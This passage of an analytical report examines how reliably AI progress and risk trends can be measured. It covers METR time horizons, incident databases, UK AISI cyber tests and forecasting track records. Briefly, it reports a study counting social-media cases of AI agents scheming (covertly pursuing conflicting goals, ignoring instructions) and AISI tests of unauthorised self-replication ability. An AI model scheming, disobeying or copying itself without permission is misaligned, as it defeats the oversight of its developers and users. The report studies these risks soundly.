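| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 7.2 months |

The last column keeps GPT-5's horizon at three hours throughout. This is a simplification, but METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5 and that removing public tasks usually changed them by only 5–10%. A trend based on two models is also unreliable. All the horizons in the table lie within METR's 95% interval, yet they imply growth rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

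### Why some errors spare the slope

If METR's recorded task lengths were all too long by a constant factor $c$, every horizon would be too long by the same factor:

$$\ln h_{\text{recorded}} = \ln c + \ln h_{\text{true}}.$$

This raises the whole line without changing its slope, so errors in human times affected horizons much more than they affected doubling times in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis.

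The same re-analysis counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Including them raised horizons by 28–47%. Even if the lower figure applied to the oldest models and the higher one to the newest, the total rise would change by only a fifth of a doubling.

An error that grows with task length does affect the slope. Suppose that recorded and true lengths are related by

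$$t_{\text{recorded}} = c\,t_{\text{true}}^{\,g}.$$

The measured growth rate is then $g$ times the true one. If recorded lengths are correct at one minute but twice the true value at 16 hours, $g$ is 1.10, and a true doubling time of 207 days would appear as 188 days. The effect is modest because the twofold error in length is spread over ten doublings. Similarly, according to the January note, errors related to length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much because METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths, roughly a factor of 10,000.

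Estimates of recent growth are less robust to this error. If the twofold error arises entirely between three and twelve hours, only one of the two measured doublings from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is real, and the true growth rate is half the measured rate. The note credits this concern to METR's Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that humans have not been timed on most of the longer tasks, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. One statistician who works with METR estimated that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed.

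The published doubling time could instead be too long if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. The recorded lengths of hard tasks would then be too short relative to those of easy ones.

### Equal multiples and unequal gains

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, the logistic model would still rely on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In an October 2026 paper, Fithian relaxed this assumption by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and allowing the relationship between difficulty and human time to be nonlinear. Difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to linear.

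Suppose that ability rises by one unit every three months and that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. The horizon then doubles every three months outside this range and about every 23 days inside it, although ability improves at the same pace throughout.

Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions for held-out task families on all 12 measures in the paper. The largest changes were for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the success curves barely changed.

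Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore a good record of rising ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are unreliable. But a forecast of when AI will complete one-month tasks depends on those labels. No task in the suite takes more than about 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that.

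The definition of success can change the slope even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum essay, defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The difference arises because people also fail more often on longer tasks. If $\beta$ is the same for every model and $b$ is the corresponding slope for people, the point where the two curves cross grows faster than the 50% horizon by a factor of

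$$\frac{\beta}{\beta - b}.$$

The essay's figures imply a factor of 3.6, so $b$ must be about 72% of $\beta$. If $b$ were 60% of $\beta$, the factor would be 2.5 and the doubling time 2.7 months. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people fail long tasks, and some of those failures were unrelated to difficulty.

### Four curves with the same past

Analysts must also choose a curve for progress over time. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four of them to METR's results with a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions to give a probability distribution for each unknown. With a straight line for ability, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months. The other curves were a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts for when models would reach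 a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years of human work:

| Curve for ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reached either threshold. Among the other three curves, the choice of curve shifts the average date by 10 months for one-month tasks and by 31 months for 125-year tasks. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so none includes this uncertainty. Moss also treated human times as exact and warned that this makes the intervals too narrow.

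A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date was even less informative. The data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date, so a forecast from this curve would mostly repeat the analyst's assumption. Forecasts from AI Futures, a group that models AI timelines, have a similar weakness. According to METR's January note, changing one parameter, which controls how quickly successive doublings speed up, can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

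Data from before 2024 may help to narrow the choice of curve. A METR researcher replied to Moss that most of the curves would probably fit the horizons since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around a visible bend in the data.

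Moss's original post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR's statisticians disagreed, arguing that the fitted logistic curve already reflects much of this variation. One of them had built a Bayesian model with 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss had counted errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap. Moss withdrew the description of METR's method, but still thought 80% horizons depended heavily on prior assumptions.

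### A proposed plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same data could support a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year peaks, fell on June 6, 2025.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of horizons. A 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 1,600 times as much squared error as a 20% miss on a 4-minute one. The S-curve therefore depends largely on the last few models and hardly at all on those from 2019 to 2022. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable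 and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so an inflection then would put the ceiling at around four. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the sample, but the interval's lower bound was 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and notes METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

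These results are strong evidence against a ceiling near four hours. Even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses private tasks and corrects for noise, is 5 hours 9 minutes. That is not far above four hours, but the ceiling could hold only if the estimates for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were much too high.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Its inflection points were in November 2024 and June 2026. This model allows rapid growth in reasoning until mid-2026, so results from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cannot refute it. Only measurements from late 2026 onwards can properly test whether growth has slowed.

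### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November 20, 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives newer measurements of public models. In January, METR had said it had too few tasks longer than two hours to evaluate future models. The new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

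Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, which doesn't support the idea of a general plateau by mid-2026. Models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but adding them makes new results harder to combine with earlier ones. When METR introduced its second suite in January, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models from the first. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the testing software. A trend from 2019 to late 2026 therefore has to combine results from different tests, and Costa's comparison of the first two suites suggested that even their growth rates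 might differ.

With enough models tested on both suites, an analyst can allow for a constant difference between them:

$$\ln h = a + bt + cS,$$

where $S$ is 1 for results from the new suite and 0 for the old. The term $cS$ removes a shift in level, but it can't correct errors that grow with task length. Suppose a model scores 16 hours, its successor scores 64, and the recorded lengths are accurate at 16 hours but twice the true length at 64. One of the two apparent doublings is then an artefact, and overlap among weaker models wouldn't reveal it.

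The type of task can matter as much as its length. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap of at least five doublings. If open-ended tasks are also harder for models than tidy ones of the same length, adding them would lower the newest horizons and hide real growth. Overestimating task lengths would raise those horizons and exaggerate growth. Testing the same models on tidy and open-ended tasks of similar, properly timed lengths would separate the two effects, but would require paying skilled people for days or weeks of work on each task.

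## Trends in risk indicators: incident counts and dangerous-capability tests

Time horizons and benchmark indices measure what AI systems can do. To forecast harm, analysts need indicators closer to risk, and they mostly use two kinds: counts of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Incident counts depend on people noticing and reporting events, so they can rise while the risk stays the same. Test scores don't depend on reporting, but they come from few models and a narrow set of tasks.

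The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, built largely from press articles. Its latest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks world news largely automatically. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. That is roughly ten times the AIID figure, which shows how much a count depends on the rules used to compile it.

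### Totals that can only rise

Both figures are cumulative. A cumulative count can't fall, because each month adds zero or more events. If the average monthly count never changes, the total is a random walk with drift, so constant risk produces a steep, nearly straight line.

The digits of π have no trend, so they can stand in for monthly incident counts from a database with no underlying change. The first 36 digits (3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and so on) give three years of data, with annual totals of 52, 63 and 58. The table shows the same events in three ways.

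| Month | Count that month | Total of last 12 months | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 3 | 71 | 80 |
| 20 | 4 | 66 | 97 |
| 24 | 4 | 63 | 115 |
| 28 | 3 | 52 | 132 |
| 32 | 5 | 58 | 155 |
| 36 | 8 | 58 | 173 |

A straight line through the 36 monthly counts has an R-squared of 0.01 and a t-statistic of 0.6, so it correctly shows no trend. A line through the cumulative total has an R-squared of 0.995 and a t-statistic of 85. The cumulative total also more than doubled in the second year, which would look alarming in a headline even though the underlying rate of incidents had not changed.

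The 12-month total rose 37% in four months and had returned to its starting level a year later. Noise and overlapping windows caused both the rise and the fall, but an analyst could easily credit a new law with the decline. Monthly counts look messier but are the right series to test.

Some claims about incidents avoid this flaw. Booth (2026), writing for TIME, used AIID data to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Annual counts can fall, so the rise in recorded incidents is real, but its cause is much harder to determine.

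### How events get into a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definitions. Biases at these stages multiply, so if the share of events passing each filter rose from 50% to 60%, the count would nearly triple even if the number of harms stayed the same.

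Press attention affects incident data in several ways. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence, and that the AI Incident Database captures only a small fraction of incidents in the media, almost all from English-language reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance, because one prolific submitter often supplies most of them. Comparisons between companies are similarly biased. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

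Counts of AIID entries by creation date also depend on editors' choices, not just on events. In the AIID's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reported 148 new entries for May to July 2026, some about recent events and others found by working through older reporting. Of the first 122, 78 have incident dates before May 2026, going back as far as January 2020.

Counting by the date of the event creates a different problem, because counts for recent periods are always incomplete. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the AIID's figures keep changing, even for past years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies the standard remedy from epidemiology, which is to estimate how long incidents typically take to reach the database and adjust recent counts accordingly.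 If editors have recorded 60% of the incidents they will eventually record for a quarter, a count of 90 becomes an estimate of 150. The correction works only if delays stay the same, and a research project that adds old incidents to the database changes them.

A change in the rules for counting incidents can make the count jump. Before November 2024, the OECD's incident monitor used a text classifier to find sentences linking an AI system to an incident. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the definition of an incident included unexpected events that led to potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". Large language models now sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until that work is complete, any trend that spans November 2024 will partly reflect the change in method.

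Publicity still affects the count under the present rules. Of nine entries dated December 2, 2026, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings about AI from people or agencies, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. Long-running stories can also count more than once, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

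New disclosure duties can have the same effect. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. When companies begin to report events they previously kept private, the incident count will rise. A break test will correctly detect this break in reporting, but an analyst could mistake it for a break in risk.

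### Incidents per what?

Dividing an incident count by a **denominator**, such as the amount of AI use, converts it into a rate. If incidents double while AI use quadruples, incidents per use fall by half. Total harm still doubles if the average incident remains equally serious. The count is more useful for planning the workload of a hospital or police force, and the rate for judging whether AI systems are becoming safer to use.

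Because AI usage is hard to measure, the OECD divides incident counts by the number of AI-related news events. Its monitor added an average of about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The monitor displayed about 17,104 entries in August 2026. Compared with the early-December figure, that implies roughly 700 new entries a month, though some could be reclassified older events. Although the count has grown, an OECD (2026) abstract reported that the number of incidents was stable relative to all AI-related news events, and the share is falling according to the monitor's own page.

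This is good evidence that growing interest in AI accounts for much of the rise in the OECD's count, but not that AI use has become safer. A wave of stories about stock prices and product launches would lower the incident share even if every user faced more danger. Shares within the incident data have the same limitation. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is rising for some and falling for others. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes can lower the share of privacy incidents even while their number grows.

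*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, finds that AI incidents have declined relative to usage. Its incident index combines entries from the AI Incident Database with company disclosures, including the number of accounts that Anthropic has banned. The number of bans depends partly on how much a company spends on detection, and some bans prevented harm. The paper argues that several of these biases inflate the index, so the true decline should be steeper. But it also warns that the press may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the decline look too steep, so the net direction of the error is unclear.

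### One cause, several records

Even with steady reporting, incidents often come in clusters. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded three events from late October 2026 under one incident number because all three occurred in tests run by the same safety-testing firm. If two AI developers had used that firm and each had disclosed an intrusion, an editor could reasonably have made two entries. An analyst measuring the trend would then have treated one firm's problem as two independent signs of rising risk.

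Incident counts can differ enormously between databases. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's monitor, but it describes another organisation's count of more than 300 incidents in one month.

A simple check for clustering compares the variance of the counts with their mean. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Let $\varphi$ be the variance divided by the mean. The standard error of a count $n$ is then

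$$SE = \sqrt{\varphi n}$$

instead of $\sqrt n$, so every interval becomes $\sqrt\varphi$ times as wide. If independent causes each produce $k$ records, with $k$ varying from cause to cause, then

$$\varphi = \frac{E[k^2]}{E[k]}.$$

Large clusters dominate this ratio. Suppose that nine causes in ten produce one record each and the tenth produces 11. The average is two records per cause, but $\varphi$ is 6.5, so 65 records carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

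Atherton's roundups provide four quarterly counts for estimating $\varphi$. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the next roundup listed 108. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, followed by the 148 for May to July. These counts have a mean of 116.5 and a variance of 454, so the variance-to-mean ratio $\varphi$ is 3.9. If events were independent and their rate constant, four counts would give a ratio above 2.6 only 5% of the time.

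The rise from 109 to 148 is 2.4 standard errors if the entries are independent, but only 1.2 after the correction. Much of the excess variation comes from 15 of the 148 entries, which concern Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton to search local coverage and work backwards. Without those entries, $\varphi$ falls to 1.7, which is within the range of chance. Atherton says that such clusters don't measure how often harms occurred.

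A high ratio can't distinguish clustering from growth, because a real trend also raises the variance, and four counts give only a rough estimate. AIID numbers rose by another 210 in the three and a half months to mid-November 2026, or about 60 entries a month, compared with 34 a year earlier. Additions to the database have clearly grown, but this doesn't show whether harms have grown as quickly.

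### A count with its own controls

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to deal with some of these problems by building a new count. They searched X for posts with screenshots or shared chats that showed AI systems scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of their developers or users. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions. The procedure was:

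1. Collect posts that matched a fixed set of search terms. There were 3,391,950 between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.
2. Use an inexpensive language model to remove irrelevant posts, which left 183,420.
3. Have a stronger model score the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and keep the 895 that scored at least 5.
4. Merge posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. General attention to the topic therefore can't explain most of the increase.

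Ordinary clustering can't explain the increase either. The study's t-statistic for the difference in daily counts implies a $\varphi$ of about 1.6. With that correction, a 95% interval for the increase runs from about 3.5-fold to 6.9-fold, only a little wider than the 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold interval for independent events. This still assumes that successive days are independent, which would be wrong if a topic stayed popular for weeks.

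The scoring is a more serious concern, since 516 of the 698 incidents had the lowest passing score. The researchers checked the scoring model against two human experts on 52 selected posts, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But a sample of 52 is too small to detect a low error rate, and wrongly accepting one post in a thousand would add about 180 false incidents. If that error rate stayed constant, though, false incidents would have grown only 1.7-fold, as the number of posts did, so they wouldn't explain the trend.

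The study does not compare the count with how much people used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. If people gave agents five times as much work in March as in October, the count could have risen fivefold with no change in how agents behave. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, and developers who adopt coding agents have more opportunities to see them misbehave. The study is good evidence that people encountered more misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that a given agent became more likely to misbehave.

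Later figures also show the danger of extending a five-month trend, which would have put the count at about 2,000 in July 2026. The OECD entry puts July's figure at over 300, nearly double June's but close to the 319 from the month to March 12. The entry calls July a record, so the think tank may have changed its rules since March, in which case the figures aren't comparable. If they are comparable, growth stopped or reversed in the spring before the July increase.

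### The UK institute's cyber trend

Tests of dangerous capabilities don't depend on press coverage. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives models a fixed set of cybersecurity tasks and estimates a time horizon, much as METR does for software. Its main figure is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, at which a model has an 80% success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

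In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were then well above both trends. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

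The two doubling times correspond to 1.5 and 2.6 doublings a year. Both estimates came from few models, and the institute says its earlier ones used even fewer. When it recalculated the later estimate with each model dropped in turn, it got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Like Epoch's resampling, this checks only whether the result depends on individual models. The period from late 2024 to February 2026 is only about 15 months long. If shocks are permanent and typically amount to one doubling a year, a 95% interval around 4.7 months would run from about 3 to 15 months, which easily includes the earlier estimate of eight.

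The institute notes that its result is close to METR's, which it puts at 4.2 months for software tasks at the same success rate. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement makes it less likely that an error in one suite fully explains the result. But they tested many of the same models over the same months, so any luck in that period affects both results.

#### Six long tasks

The task suite limits what the newest results can show. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after the institute lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

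A model with a true success rate of 80% on tasks of this kind would solve all six about 26% of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). Even a model with a 61% rate would solve all six about one time in 20. Repeated attempts at the same six tasks add little evidence. The results therefore don't prove that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon exceeds eight hours. They also don't rule out a horizon of several days, because the suite has no tasks long enough to make the model fail.

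The institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, including only a few of the six longest. Experts estimated the remaining times, so the lengths of the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, are the least certain.

Using a success threshold of 80% instead of 50% keeps strong models measurable for longer, because their horizons are shorter at the higher threshold. If success falls at the same rate with task length for every model, the two thresholds give different horizons but the same doubling time. In November 2025, the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds. Newer models may follow a different curve, and the institute says it can't tell how sharply their reliability would fall on longer tasks.

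The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. In larger simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and recent models gain the most from the extra tokens. Using the same limit for every model makes the results comparable, but they understate what the newest models can do and probably how quickly maximum capability has grown.

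Those simulations, which the institute calls cyber ranges, use small networks without active defences and begin after the attacker has gained access. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete the other, in three of ten. These results support the view that the high scores on short tasks reflect broader ability. The institute doesn't estimate a trend from the ranges because there are only two.

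#### Self-replication

The AI Security Institute also tests for abilities that a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes a fast increase in these abilities. That article is based on the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 models but only about two years of testing, a short span for estimating a growth rate.

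Percentage scores on dangerous-capability tests saturate like other benchmark scores. A model that succeeds on separate steps may still be unable to complete the whole sequence against real security measures.

One result in the same report avoids these problems because it compares two groups rather than measuring a trend. According to Transformer, non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The comparison shows how much the tested models helped those participants, but not when any future threshold will be reached.

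### Acting on an uncertain trend

The institute describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model, "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and says the data don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well it would perform against defended systems. But it concludes that organisations should invest in basic security now.

These positions are consistent, because a decision can require much less certainty than a scientific claim. Suppose that a precaution costs $C$ and would avert a loss $L$ if rapid growth continues, which has probability $p$. Taking the precaution is worthwhile on average if

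$$pL > C.$$

If being unprepared for rapid growth would cause a loss 20 times the cost of preparing, a probability of rapid growth above 5% is enough to justify preparing. The probability could easily be higher than that even when the trend fails a significance test. Waiting for a statistically reliable estimate is also risky, since improving security takes time and the models continue to improve while analysts collect data.

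Uncertainty about a trend can also mean that the danger is closer than projected. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Starting from the model's release in September 2025, those would take until August 2027 at 4.7 months per doubling, or until the end of 2028 at eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's eight-hour tasks by the spring of 2026. Six tasks are too few to establish exactly how far ahead of schedule the models were, but an organisation that had planned around the slower trend would have had little reason to feel safe.

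The main objection to this reasoning is that it can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. False alarms also use up money and attention, and they make the next warning less credible. Some precautions could even increase the risk, for example if restricting access to strong models kept them from defenders who need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

The evidence required for a precaution should therefore depend on how burdensome it is. Security updates and reliable backups also protect against human attackers, so they are worthwhile whether the doubling time is four months or eight. A long ban on releasing a type of model is far more burdensome and gives up real benefits, so it needs stronger support, such as direct evidence that a model can defeat defended systems, rather than just a trend fitted to a few data points.

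## What forecast records show, and when the artefacts matter

Many technologies have longer histories than AI, so analysts can check how accurate extrapolations of their trends would have been. In the broadest such check, past growth was a useful guide to future growth, but errors rose quickly with the forecast horizon.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and polystyrene. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they took the average yearly change in log cost over the previous $m$ years, multiplied it by $\tau$, and added the result to the latest log cost.

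The error of such a forecast has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_1 + \dots + n_\tau).$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average step, $\hat\mu$ is its estimate and each $n$ is a future shock with variance $K^2$. An average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ turns this into $K^2\tau^2/m$. The future shocks add $K^2\tau$, so

$$\text{variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

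When the forecast horizon equals the length of the data ($\tau = m$), uncertainty about the growth rate adds as much to the forecast variance as all the future shocks together. With six years of data, growth-rate uncertainty accounts for a seventh of the variance one year ahead, half at six years and two-thirds at twelve.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each technology, they started from a past year, used only the five yearly changes up to that year, and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Most overlapped, so they also ran the procedure on simulated technologies to learn how much the results could vary by chance, as in a placebo simulation.

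Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because a year of fast progress tended to precede another fast year, so shocks built up more than independent ones would. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the record well. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, it gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. The simple formula gives about 1% from the same inputs.

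Random-walk forecasts were also more accurate on average than forecasts from a fixed trend, especially over short periods. Most of the series were too short for unit-root tests to be useful, so comparing forecasts was a better way to choose between the two models.

The study also allows a rough estimate of $K$ for AI, which can't be estimated from a dozen models. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. At the growth rate of METR's time horizons, 1.22 a year in natural logs, the curves imply a typical yearly shock of 0.8 or 1.4 doublings. One doubling a year, the figure used in earlier examples, is therefore a reasonable assumption. It is still a guess, because the study's data are costs rather than time horizons, and no technology in the sample improved as fast as time horizons have grown.

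The record makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it was. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over their full history wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends held among technologies that did improve, but they are weaker evidence about the risk that progress stops. Even among these technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted at the longest horizons.

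Agreement between forecasting methods adds little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. An analyst who extrapolates AI progress against both the date and total compute should expect those two forecasts to have similar errors too.

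### Predictors that stopped predicting

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used only a technology's own past. Forecasts that rely on a second variable have a much worse record in finance, where economists have tested them on more than a century of data.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined variables that earlier studies had found to predict the equity premium, the return on shares above a short-term interest rate. For each year, they fitted a regression to the data available at the time and predicted the following year. They compared its errors with those of a much simpler forecast, the average premium up to that date:

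$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error using the predictor}}{\text{mean squared error using the past average}}.$$

A negative value means an investor would have done better to ignore the predictor. The table shows four predictors that were statistically significant when fitted to the full sample. All figures include a small penalty for the number of predictors.

| Predictor | Fit to full sample | Forecasts, full test period | Forecasts, 1976–2005 |
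|---|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to share price | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Share issues relative to share and debt issues | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

A regression on all the standard predictors at once fitted the past better than any of these four, with an R-squared of 13.8%, but its forecasts were very poor, with an R-squared of −139%. Only one predictor in the table had a positive forecasting record, and that record was due to the oil shock of 1973–75. A single unusual episode can make a predictor look good for decades, and the arrival of reasoning models could have the same effect in AI data.

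Another of their results shows how hindsight can enter a test meant to exclude it. One predictor compares consumption with wealth and income, using weights that an analyst must estimate. Its forecasting R-squared was 16.8% when the weights were estimated from the whole sample, but −4.3% when they were estimated only from data available at the time. A back-test on the ECI has the same weakness if it uses today's revised scores.

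Critics objected that out-of-sample tests have low power, so a real predictor could fail them. Welch and Goyal replied that low power should produce poor forecasts early on, when there are few data to learn from, and better ones later, but their predictors did the opposite. They also simulated data in which the ratio of book value to price predicted returns. In simulations where the full-sample fit was significant, the forecasts passed the out-of-sample test 67% of the time, and none did as badly as the forecasts made from real data.

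Campbell and Thompson (2008) were more optimistic in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*. They found that most predictors with significant full-sample fits beat the historical average once the analyst ruled out implausible results, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign. The gains were small but large enough to matter to investors. They also showed that a real and stable predictor can easily forecast badly for a long time. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, found significant gains from averaging the forecasts of many predictors, even though individual predictors failed.

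These replies show that some predictability may exist, but not that an analyst can identify a good predictor from its past fit. Newer predictors haven't done much better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 variables proposed after the original study. More than a third were no longer significant even in the full sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly.

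The simple forecast that future change will equal the average past change was hard to beat in finance and also worked for technology costs. A proposed leading indicator of AI progress should have to beat it too.

### How AI forecasts have fared

Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation for METR is old enough to check. Their fitted line doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, so its value at any earlier date can be calculated. The table compares the line with METR's later measurements and with a random-walk forecast that starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and grows at the same rate. The last measurement is the largest that *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports from METR's data.

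| Model | Fitted line | Counting forward from o3 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
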